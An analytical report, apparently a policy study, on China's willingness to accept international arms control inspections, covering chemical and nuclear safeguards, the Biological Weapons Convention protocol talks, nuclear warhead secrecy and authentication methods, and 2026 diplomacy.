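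This reply is about police work, but the American question was about military research. China could answer that the research is defensive, which the convention allows, but outsiders have little way to check this. The two governments used to hold regular consultations on chemical and biological weapons, but an American official told The Washington Times (2024) that China had postponed them since 2020. In November 2024, American under secretary of state Bonnie Jenkins repeated the concerns at an OPCW conference, according to The Washington Times (2025).

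Hundreds of plant inspections do little to settle this dispute. Fentanyl and most venoms are not on the convention's schedules, so China need not declare a laboratory that studies them. Inspectors could reach an undeclared laboratory through a challenge inspection, but the State Department says it prefers to try diplomacy first, and it has published no evidence that would clearly justify requesting one.

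### Nuclear sites that China volunteers

The CWC gives all its members the same duties, but duties under nuclear safeguards differ between states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. China, as a recognised nuclear power, accepts safeguards only under a "voluntary offer" agreement, in force since 1989.

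| | A state without nuclear weapons | China |
|---|---|---|
| Material under safeguards | All of it | Material at civilian sites the IAEA selects |
| Choice of sites | Every site that holds such material | The IAEA picks from a list that China draws up |
| Removing a site from safeguards | Not while it holds such material | China can take it off the list |
| Additional Protocol, if in force | Wider access, to look for undeclared activity | Mainly reports on China's dealings with states without nuclear weapons |

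The IAEA inspects very few of China's civilian nuclear facilities. Its annual reports from the 2010s list three Chinese sites where it applied safeguards: a power plant at Qinshan, a small research reactor near Beijing, and a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province. China now has more than 55 power reactors. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes that China voluntarily placed "its civilian nuclear facilities" under safeguards, which could be read as all of them.

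The IAEA's limited budget is part of the reason for this low number. China already has hundreds of nuclear weapons, so inspectors who found material missing from a Chinese power plant would learn little about whether China was building a bomb. The agency prefers to spend its money in countries where missing material could mean a new nuclear power. Similarly, it inspects only a few of the hundreds of facilities that the United States offers. A Chinese site can still be useful to the IAEA for training and developing methods. The Shaanxi plant uses Russian centrifuges, and Chinese, Russian and IAEA experts worked together on how to inspect it.

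In early 2002, China became the first nuclear-armed state to complete its domestic procedures for an Additional Protocol. The concession was limited because China's reports under the protocol mainly help inspectors find secret nuclear work in other countries.

Neither agreement obliges China to open a warhead factory or a military reactor. The enrichment plant is the most sensitive site on the IAEA's list, because the same technology can produce fuel or bomb material. China's willingness to open the plant suggests that it can tolerate inspectors near valuable technology when it has chosen the site. But this constrains China less than it would most countries, since safeguards on a plant in Shaanxi do not restrict what China makes elsewhere.

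### The missing plutonium figures

China has also stopped publishing figures for its civilian plutonium. In 1997 it and eight other countries agreed on guidelines under which each reports its civilian stock to the IAEA every year. China reported 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016. This was a small stock, enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's estimate of roughly 8 kilograms per bomb. By 2025 China had published no figure for any later year.

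The guidelines are voluntary, and China broke no treaty when it stopped reporting. The lack of reports worried other governments more because China was at the time building plants in Gansu to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and two fast reactors in Fujian that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. China describes these projects as civilian, but the Pentagon has warned that the reactors could supply material for a larger arsenal.

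An annual figure would not resolve that question, because nobody inspects the stock behind it, but it would give outsiders a number to compare with the output of the new plants. A sudden fall would require an explanation. Beijing wants stricter verification of Japan's nuclear activities, yet Japan still publishes its figures.

This lapse in plutonium reporting reveals more about China's nuclear caution than its safeguards agreement does. China continued to host inspectors at a few listed sites, where they could learn little about its weapons, but it stopped reporting on plutonium as its civilian programme was becoming large enough to affect the military balance.

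### What the inspected sites have in common

China accepts routine inspection at sites it has declared, most of them civilian. An international organisation sends the inspectors, so no rival government chooses the target. The rules also treat China no worse than its rivals. Every member of the chemical convention has the same obligations. Under nuclear safeguards, China's obligations are lighter than those of most countries and similar to those of the other recognised nuclear powers.

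Because these conditions usually occur together, it is hard to tell which of them China would give up. One small clue is that the OPCW has visited the military facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence, under rules that apply to every member and at an address that China supplied. China did not treat military ownership as a reason to keep inspectors out, at least for a small laboratory.

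## A verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but gives nobody the right to check whether its parties comply. For more than twenty years China has called for a legally binding verification protocol, and the United States has refused to negotiate one. At first sight, China's support for a protocol is the strongest evidence that it would let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites it had not chosen.

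### Why biology is hard to verify

A chemical weapons programme needs large amounts of particular substances, which inspectors can compare with a plant's declaration. Biological agents grow, so a laboratory can keep a small vial of a pathogen and produce a dangerous quantity in a fermenter within weeks. A government can therefore have a weapons programme without a stockpile for inspectors to find.

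A fermenter is weak evidence of a weapons program, because vaccine makers use the same ones. An observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons project. Fluegel (2025) writes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some experts on the convention increasingly believe true verification may be impossible for this reason.

The convention bans anything relevant to biological weapons unless a country holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Analysts call this rule the general purpose criterion (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). It keeps up with science because it covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But finding anthrax bacteria in a laboratory freezer does not prove a violation, because the inspector must still judge whether the laboratory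 has a good reason to keep that much. The Chinese and Russian draft treaty on space weapons has a similar weakness.

Laboratories that comply with the convention also have secrets. A drug company's strains and production methods are worth money, and a military laboratory's vaccine research may show which diseases the country's soldiers are not protected against.

### The draft protocol of 2001

In 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate measures to strengthen the convention. The group held 24 sessions between January 1995 and August 2001, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. About 55 countries took an active part. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, put forward a 210-page compromise text, according to Rissanen's report from Geneva, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001).

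Under Tóth's text, each country would have declared the sites and activities that posed the greatest potential threat. Inspectors would then have visited some of the declared sites, chosen at random. Countries that declared more facilities would have been more likely to receive a visit, but the text capped visits to each country and each site. It also exempted many large makers of drugs and antibiotics, at least until a review within five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*.

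If a declaration raised questions, or seemed to leave out a site, another country could ask for consultations. If consultations failed, inspectors could make a clarification visit with the host's agreement. If the host refused, the requesting country could ask an Executive Council to make the visit compulsory. A country that suspected an actual violation could request an investigation anywhere, much like a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

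Supporters of the text wanted a government that was considering a secret programme to be less sure of hiding it, though they did not expect the text to expose every such programme. If that government blocked a visit, the refusal would itself be informative.

### What China objected to

China engaged with the details of the talks. Its *List of biological agents and toxins* (1995) ran to three pages, and its nine-page *Declaration formats* (1998) covered what countries should report about their biodefence programmes. Declarations remained a difficulty for China. In its list of the compromises that a final deal would need, the CBW Conventions Bulletin named Iran and the non-aligned countries on export controls, Russia on definitions, and China on declared information.

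When Tóth's text appeared, China was perhaps its harshest critic, according to Rissanen. It objected to four parts of the text.

- Clarification visits. These would go to places about which another government had doubts, and the council could impose them.
- The decision to investigate. The dispute was over how the council would decide whether an investigation went ahead. If China followed its line from the test-ban talks, it wanted a vote to approve each one, with a high threshold.
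- Declaration triggers. These are the criteria that determine which sites a country must declare, and so which ones inspectors might visit at random.
- Transfers. China wanted fewer restrictions on trade in biological equipment and materials.

The last objection, a long-standing one, was about trade. In Article X of the convention, parties promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. But Western governments coordinate their export controls on pathogens and fermenters through the Australia Group, an informal body that does not include China. Many developing countries consider such controls a breach of Article X.

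China called for more peaceful cooperation under article 10 early in the talks, in *Specific measures to strengthen implementation of article 10 of the BTWC* (1997). One draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group included a promise never to use the convention to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. The passage was in square brackets, meaning that some countries had not accepted it, and the draft does not identify its sponsors. After the talks failed, China continued to press for cooperation. It asked for an end to "unreasonable limitations" on cooperation in a paper for the 2011 review conference, and in 2016 it proposed with Pakistan a new regime for export controls and cooperation.

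China may have been willing to accept inspections in return for looser export controls. The demand may also have been a convenient obstacle, since the exporting countries were never likely to give up control of their licences.

### The American refusal

On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers representing more than 50 of the 55 or so negotiating countries said that Tóth's text should be the basis for a final decision. The next day the United States rejected it and said no amendment could save it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed within weeks. That November, China called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable" (Rissanen, 2001, *Calm After the Storm*).

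China has repeated the charge ever since. In September 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said the United States alone had obstructed a protocol for some 20 years (CGTN, 2021). At that year's meetings many countries, mostly non-aligned, also asked for negotiations to resume. Several Western governments replied that the lack of agreement on a protocol should not hold up other improvements, according to SIPRI.

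American opposition to a protocol makes China's support for one hard to interpret. A Chinese government that was ready to open its laboratories would call for a protocol, but so would one that wanted no inspectors and expected Washington to keep them out. The second government would give up nothing by making the call, and would please developing countries and embarrass the United States. Twenty years of such calls therefore don't help to show whether China would accept inspectors. China's behaviour when a protocol seemed close is better evidence, and so is any access it has offered without one.

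The parties came closest to a protocol in the spring of 2001. The new Bush administration was sceptical but had not yet refused, so Chinese negotiators had to consider that the text might become binding. China then opposed the provisions for sending inspectors to suspected sites. This doesn't prove that it would have rejected the protocol, because it bargained the same way over the nuclear test ban, won part of what it wanted and signed. China would probably have accepted a protocol with weaker investigations, but it is unclear whether it would have accepted Tóth's.

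### What China has proposed since 2022

In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group's mandate leaves the 1994 mandate in place, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), so the authority to negotiate a protocol still formally exists.

China submitted a working paper on verification to the group. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), the paper argued that a verification mechanism was the most effective way to ensure compliance, and that the group should prepare for new negotiations. Ambassador Shen Jian urged "some countries" to stop creating obstacles (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*, 2024). In a November 2025 white paper, China's State Council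 Information Office repeated the call for a binding protocol and backed a new international agency for biological arms control.

Neither the speech nor the white paper mentions visits to laboratories, let alone who would choose the laboratory or how many votes an investigation would need. China's proposals on test-ban and chemical inspections were far more detailed, and in both cases it expected the rules to apply to Chinese sites. Its vagueness about biology suggests that it does not expect inspectors soon.

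Other governments have been vague too, which weakens this inference. When the working group debated verification in August 2025, delegates broadly agreed that it should start with national declarations, which an international body would evaluate. They had much less to say about what should happen next, according to CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025). Some suggested practice inspections, which countries had also tried during the earlier talks.

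A practice inspection would be a good test of China's intentions, because it needs no treaty and no American consent. China could invite foreign experts to try out verification methods at a laboratory of its choice. Neither Shen's speech nor the white paper includes such an invitation.

China does offer information and staff. It has filed a voluntary report under the convention every year since 1989, covering its highest-security laboratories, biodefence research and vaccine plants, among other things, though nobody can check what it reports. Many parties file less regularly, and only 113 filed in 2024. China has also put forward experts and laboratories for the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged biological or chemical attacks, and has hosted several laboratory exercises. This prepares Chinese scientists to take part in investigations, but does not give investigators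 access to Chinese sites.

### The American proposal of September 2025

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel considered this a meaningful change of rhetoric from a country that had resisted verification for decades, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". If the United States had really dropped its resistance, China would have had to decide what inspections it would accept.

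China's answer was noncommittal. A month later, at the UN committee on disarmament, the United States was encouraging countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI. In the same committee, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) welcomed "concrete proposals from all sides" on verification but did not mention the American proposal.

Trump's announcement gave China very little to accept or refuse. It did not say what data the system would use or who would run it, and Fluegel found no further action by early December. Trump also introduced the system with references to the COVID-19 pandemic and reckless laboratory experiments, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, and Beijing could easily have taken these as aimed at China.

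China might have objected to a more detailed proposal. Among other uses for AI, Fluegel suggests scanning public information for signs of covert weapons programmes. China could object to that on the same grounds as it objected to national intelligence in the test-ban talks.

### Deadlock without a Chinese veto

The working group decides by consensus, so any member can block it, but China does not appear to be the one blocking it. In December 2024, Russia stopped a plan to hold a special conference and create two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for peaceful cooperation (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). The 2025 sessions ended in procedural deadlock. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions.

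The United States is still resisting verification. In February 2026 it proposed that future talks focus on the duties not to have biological weapons and to destroy any existing ones. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. Some wanted verification to cover Article X too, and this might oblige exporting countries to justify their refusals to sell. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding".

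In the published accounts of the August session, China spoke only once, about the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Chinese and foreign researchers wrote in 2021. The United States wanted to delete the reference to the guidelines from the draft. China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Much of the negotiation was private, and China may have said more about verification there.

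China has criticized its partners less than it has criticized the United States, at least in public. It issued a joint statement with Russia on strengthening the convention in October 2021. When Shen addressed the UN committee in October 2025, he did not mention that Russia had stopped the special conference less than a year earlier.

The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will follow in 2027. By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, including a proposal that the review conference create a further group to discuss compliance and verification. That group might meet for 20 days a year, at a cost of about $600,000. If the December session succeeds, it would start another round of talks, and compulsory visits to Chinese laboratories would still be years away.

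### Accusations about weapons programmes

The United States doubts that China has always complied with the convention. The State Department has assessed in its compliance reports that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It says it cannot establish that China eliminated the programme, and it has raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes. China says it has never had biological weapons.

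A biological protocol with compulsory declarations would require China either to admit to a past programme, as it did with chemical weapons, or to repeat its denial in a declaration that others could investigate. This could help explain why China has been cautious about what countries should declare, though a government with nothing to hide might be just as cautious about disclosing its current biodefence work.

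China has also made accusations. In 2021 Li urged the United States to meet its obligations transparently, according to China Daily's *US urged to obey weapons convention* (2021), and in their joint statement that October, China and Russia complained about American biological laboratories abroad. In November 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate its claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, which Fluegel describes as disinformation. Only Russia and China voted in favour. China thus supported investigating a rival on thin evidence, the kind of abuse it has warned about when discussing inspections that might take place in China.

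### The COVID-19 origins inquiry

Foreigners asked to examine Chinese laboratories during the search for the origin of COVID-19, although that search was not arms control. In early 2021 an international team organised by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in Wuhan, where the first known cases had appeared, and visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The head of the WHO said afterwards that the team had struggled to get raw data. In July 2021 China rejected a plan for a second phase that would have included audits of laboratories in the city. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied genetic sequences from many early patients or the information the group had requested about laboratory work and safety.

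Some analysts see this as a preview of how China would treat biological inspectors. The institute organised eight training workshops for developing countries between 2017 and 2025, so it is not closed to foreigners in general. China also admitted the WHO team but withheld records that might have settled the question.

The comparison is limited because the WHO had no legal right to inspect, and China had not promised to admit WHO investigators. The request also came while American politicians were blaming China for the pandemic and some were demanding compensation. China has admitted inspectors hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it did promise access. The inquiry is therefore better evidence of how China responds to a voluntary request that carries an accusation than of how it would behave under a treaty it had helped to write.

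## Nuclear warhead secrecy and the refusal of three-way talks

China argued hard over the terms on which inspectors could visit chemical plants and its test site. It has never reached that stage with nuclear warheads because it has never joined negotiations to limit them. It has also never published how many it has. Analysts use the term "opacity" for this deliberate secrecy about the number, type and location of weapons.

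Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, point out that most nuclear-armed states, not only China, have never disclosed the size of their arsenals. But China has barely acknowledged even its three new missile silo fields, which are visible in commercial satellite images.

### Why a small force might need secrecy

The argument that disclosure favours the stronger side rests on three premises.

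1. A country can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back.
2. A large force can survive by outnumbering the warheads an attacker can spare. A small force survives only if the attacker cannot find all of it.
3. Inspections and detailed declarations would show an attacker where to look.

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much this depends on size. Suppose one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a missile whose position the attacker knows. Two warheads then have a 96% chance, because the probability that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Suppose the attacker can spend 1,000 warheads, aims no more than two at each missile, and can find half of the missiles without any help. The last two columns add a missile defence that shoots down 100 warheads, assuming each surviving missile carries one warhead.

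| Missiles before the attack | Survive if the attacker finds half | Survive if it finds all | Get past the defence if it finds half | Get past the defence if it finds all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 104 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 200 | 420 | 100 |

The figures are averages. Full disclosure also gives a force of 20 a 44% chance of losing every missile (0.96^20), compared with about 1 in 3,500 for a force of 200. Against 1,000 missiles, the attacker has only one warhead for each, so about 200 survive even if it knows every location. With 2,000 warheads, about 40 would survive.

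In the 1990s China had roughly 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. With a force that small, its deterrent could depend on keeping the missiles' locations secret.

The weakest premise is that inspections reveal where weapons are. Some do, but a country can disclose how many weapons it has without disclosing their locations. Inspectors under the START treaty counted Russia's truck-mounted missiles at their bases, but the crews could still patrol a much larger area without reporting their positions. A missile submarine can likewise open its hatches for inspection in port and then hide at sea.

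Chinese specialists answer that an attacker who has found 20 missiles but does not know whether there are 20 or 40 can't be confident of destroying them all. A country with a very small force therefore has reason to keep the total secret too. This argument becomes less convincing as the force grows, since few governments would risk a strike that left even eight missiles to hit their cities.

### Whether the argument still holds at 620 warheads

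Kristensen and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that China had about 620 warheads, and SIPRI gives the same figure. In 2020 the Pentagon's estimate was in the low 200s. The Pentagon now expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, but since its 2022 report it has not repeated a projection of about 1,500 by 2035. SIPRI puts the totals, including retired warheads, at 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia.

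Not all of China's warheads threaten the United States. The July estimate, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), assigns 100 of them to the DF-26, which has a range of 4,000 km. Others may not yet have a working missile. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, where China is still bringing missiles into service. China's deterrent against the United States is therefore smaller than 620 suggests, but well above 20.

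Most of the recent growth is in weapons that China can't protect by keeping their locations secret. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into the three silo fields in the north, according to SIPRI, and was completing 30 more silos in mountains in the east. Silos can't move, and foreign satellites have photographed all of these, so China would lose nothing by confirming their coordinates.

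China still keeps secret which silos are armed. An attacker who had to hit each of the 320 silos in the northern fields with two warheads would need 640. If inspectors had shown which silos held nuclear missiles, and only 160 did, the attacker would need 320 and could use the rest on other targets. Secrecy once prevented an attacker from finding the force at all. It still helps China, but now by increasing the number of warheads an attack would require.

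China's preparations to launch on warning also make secrecy about its silos less important. Submarines and mobile launchers still need to stay hidden, but treaty rules could protect them as START's rules did.

The best remaining case for secrecy concerns the warheads themselves. Kristensen and colleagues think that China stores nearly all of them away from their launchers. They add that Xi Jinping's purge of officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes him less likely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. To count the warheads, an inspector would have to visit the storage sites, which are probably few and would be very valuable targets. Separate storage therefore makes the warheads more awkward to inspect, although it also makes China's no-first-use pledge more believable.

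Secrecy also hurts China, because rivals make their own guesses about its arsenal. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice what the Pentagon counted in 2020. Chinese officials now call American estimates exaggerated but don't offer a figure. An exaggerated estimate may deter an attack, but it also gives Washington a reason to build more weapons.

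### The changing price of joining talks

In 1982 China's foreign minister, Huang Hua, set out the country's oldest condition for joining nuclear disarmament talks. He told the UN that China would take part once the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. Later in the 1980s, when the two superpowers began to negotiate cuts of about that size, Chinese officials replaced this figure with a demand for "drastic" reductions.

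By the usual outside estimates, both countries have cut their warheads by more than three-quarters since 1982. They long ago exceeded the reductions that the original condition required, but they never met it in full because they have not stopped improving their warheads. Beijing's wording has not changed. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, asked the state with the largest arsenal for "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

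"Drastic" and "substantive" have no defined threshold, so nobody else can show that the condition has been met. A government that wanted to stay out of talks indefinitely would choose such words, but so might one that expected the right number to depend on things besides warheads, such as missile defences.

In 2019 President Trump called for a three-way arms control agreement with Russia and China, and in December his administration formally invited Beijing to a dialogue on strategic security. China declined. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, had Chinese flags placed at empty seats and posted a photograph of them. The next month Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would gladly join if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

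The US invitation to three-way talks was hard to see as a serious proposal, because Washington never explained what China would be limiting. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, the figure in New START, would have let China expand its arsenal about sevenfold, while a freeze would have left it permanently far behind the United States and Russia. China's refusal therefore shows little about whether it would have rejected a carefully designed proposal.

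The talks of November 2023 are better evidence because the United States asked for less. They were the first discussions of nuclear arms control between the two governments in nearly five years, and American officials suggested modest steps such as notifying each other of missile launches. China did not agree to a second round. Feng recounts in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that China suspended the consultations in July 2024, saying that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised" the political atmosphere.

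Those consultations would not have brought inspectors into China, so fear of inspection cannot explain why they ended. Two months later China notified some countries before it launched a missile into the Pacific, much the kind of step the Americans had wanted. It was apparently willing to give notice as a courtesy but not to discuss making it an obligation.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

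China never belonged to New START but benefited from it, because the treaty limited the number of warheads that the United States and Russia could each aim at any country. In September 2025, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged the two countries to resume carrying it out, according to CGTN's *China calls on U.S., Russia to uphold nuclear disarmament responsibilities* (2025). President Putin offered to keep observing the limits after the treaty lapsed. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump rejected the offer and that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

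The American and Chinese governments now use each other's weapons as a reason to avoid limits. Cook (2026) reports in *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* that the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno defended the treaty's end partly by pointing to China's build-up. China points to the size of the American arsenal. If the United States responds to the expiry by deploying more warheads, the calculated number of surviving weapons from a Chinese force of 1,000 will fall from 200 towards 40, and secrecy will matter more again.

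With New START over, the United States can also no longer say that it is asking China to do what it does itself. American and Russian inspectors used to visit each other's missile bases, but neither country has hosted such a visit since early 2020.

### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and, with Putin, in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response. The Chinese foreign minister's account did not mention nuclear arms control but described an agreement to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The White House adopted nearly the same words, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026).

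In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side would gain by striking first or racing to build more weapons. Davenport notes that the Chinese phrase covers politics and economics as much as the military balance. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that Xi repeated the phrase at the White House in September, added "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and then spoke of trade. The phrase does not commit China to anything about its weapons, but it fits Beijing's long-standing view that political relations must improve before nuclear talks can succeed.

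According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, the White House said on 25 September that Trump had called for arms control negotiations between the United States, Russia and China. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied on 16 October that China's forces were not on the same level as those of the other two countries. She had given much the same answer in November 2025, when she called the demand "unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible", according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk* (2025).

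In Shenzhen on 19 November the three presidents nevertheless promised a dialogue "on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The promise is one sentence in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which also covers UN reform and petroleum. The declaration contains no limits, timetable or means of verification. Kimball points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 with no tangible results on disarmament.

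Xi's published remarks called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat the condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission may be a sign of flexibility, or it may be a host's courtesy, since two of his officials had restated the condition only a month earlier.

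Trump gave a more specific account of the Chinese position that morning, telling Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 weapons. China has not confirmed this, and Trump may have been speaking loosely. If the figure is real, it is close to the 1982 condition, since a cut of 2,000 would remove slightly more than half of the usable American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads.

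### How to confirm a warhead without seeing it

Past treaties mostly relied on counts of missiles, bombers and launchers to infer or limit the number of warheads. That method suits a country that keeps its warheads on its missiles, but it would work badly for China, where a missile count reveals little about how many warheads are in storage. A serious limit on China's arsenal would probably require inspectors to count the warheads themselves, which would mean confirming that a sealed container holds a real one.

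Physicists call this authentication. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons, and a good detector can identify them through the wall of a container. But a detailed gamma-ray spectrum can also expose design secrets, because it can reveal the composition of the plutonium and hint at its mass and the materials around it.

The usual remedy is an information barrier, a sealed computer placed between the detector and the inspector. The computer analyses the full measurement, discards it, and turns on a green or red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts developed such systems between 1996 and 2002.

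The computer can apply either of two tests. An attribute test checks properties such as whether the container holds more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. This test is simple, but a host country could pass it with plutonium that was never in a weapon. Template matching compares the radiation from each container with that from a reference warhead of the same type. It is much harder to fool as long as the reference is genuine, so inspectors might take the reference from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, where a country would be unlikely to deploy a fake.

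Both sides must trust the sealed computer. The host worries that it secretly stores the spectrum, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. One answer is to build two identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype around a 1970s processor, reasoning that nobody at the time could have put a backdoor in it for this purpose.

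In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in *Nature* for confirming that a warhead is genuine without recording its secret design. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a neutron detector. The host preloads the detector with 700 counts, without telling the inspector the number, and after the test it reads 1,000. Every detector reads 1,000 if the warhead is genuine, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape. A fake that added only 250 counts would leave the total at 950.

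A cheating host might preload the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under test. If the sets differ, the host has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. After five rounds, the chance that the host has been caught is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

### Chinese research on authentication

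Chinese weapons scientists know this field well. Du Xiangwan, a senior figure at the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, edited a textbook on the science of nuclear arms control in 1996. In 2008 Liu Suping and colleagues published an article in *Chinese Physics C* on template identification, which uses gamma-ray spectra to determine whether a warhead or component belongs to a particular type.

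In 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposed combining a zero-knowledge method, like the one in *Nature*, with machine learning. They trained a program on simulated nuclear components, some with weapons-grade uranium and some without. In their design, a plastic wall with 400 holes between the object and the detectors scrambled the signal enough to hide the object's shape.

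This published work by Chinese scientists makes it harder to argue that China refuses warhead inspections because it doesn't understand how to protect its designs. It is weak evidence that China intends to accept inspections, because a government also needs such expertise to judge other countries' proposals and to know what inspections of its own warheads might reveal. China's diplomats have not proposed trying these methods on a Chinese warhead.

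Authentication can confirm that a declared item is a warhead, but it cannot show that there are no others elsewhere. That would still require something like a challenge inspection. Inspecting warheads where they are stored would also reveal those locations. A host could try to avoid this by moving the containers to a common site, although other countries' satellites might track the trucks back to the storage sites.

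### Never, or for a price

Some analysts think China will not accept limits or inspections on any terms. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook there is "no real chance of China entering into arms control". Sean King, a consultant whom Feng quotes, says Beijing simply wants more nuclear weapons. Feng thinks Chinese leaders have learned to use the promise of talks, and the threat of leaving them, to win concessions elsewhere. An American arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion was still waiting for Trump's approval in November, and Trump has called it a good negotiating chip.

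If Feng is right, China's conditions for joining talks are political. That does not establish what conditions, if any, would persuade it to open a storage site to inspectors.

The alternative view is that Beijing would trade some openness for limits on missile defence. The table shows that if a country hides 200 missiles as effectively as in the example, a defence that stops 100 warheads cuts its retaliation from 104 warheads to 4. Such a country could value a limit on interceptors more than secrecy about the size of its arsenal.

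Chinese complaints fit this view. In May 2026 China and Russia issued a joint statement warning of "serious negative consequences for international security" from Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a multilayer missile shield, the South China Morning Post reported. They also called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*.

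In negotiations, China has also linked verified limits on its own weapons programme to limits on American missile defences. Around the turn of the century, it would not let the Conference on Disarmament begin work on a verified ban on making fissile material for weapons unless the conference also negotiated on weapons in space, where China expected the United States to put missile defences. It dropped that demand in 2003. China could also have been using the demand to delay the ban.

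The risk for China in such a bargain is that the United States could resume building interceptors after learning where China's warheads are, and China could not take that information back. The United States left the treaty that limited its missile defences in 2002, after giving six months' notice. China would therefore have good reason to start with disclosures that lose their value over time or reveal no locations, such as launch notices or a total number of warheads, and to leave storage sites until last, if it opened them at all.

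It is probably too strong to predict that China will never accept more disclosure, because its nuclear force is growing into one that could survive it. But that growth also reduces China's need for a deal. It can respond to 100 more American interceptors by building 100 more missiles, without American consent or inspectors. The United States has not offered to limit its missile defences since 2002, so China has never had to refuse a deal that exchanged such limits for disclosure.

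## Inspection of other countries, chiefly Iran and North Korea

China has voted several times to send inspectors into other countries, though it keeps them away from its own warheads. In November 2002 it joined a unanimous UN Security Council in demanding that Iraq give inspectors immediate, unconditional access to any site they chose. It also supported inspections in Iran and North Korea, and helped to negotiate some of them. China could have vetoed any of the resolutions it voted for.

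In September 2026, however, China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council for breaching its safeguards obligations, and eight days later it vetoed a panel to monitor sanctions on Iran.

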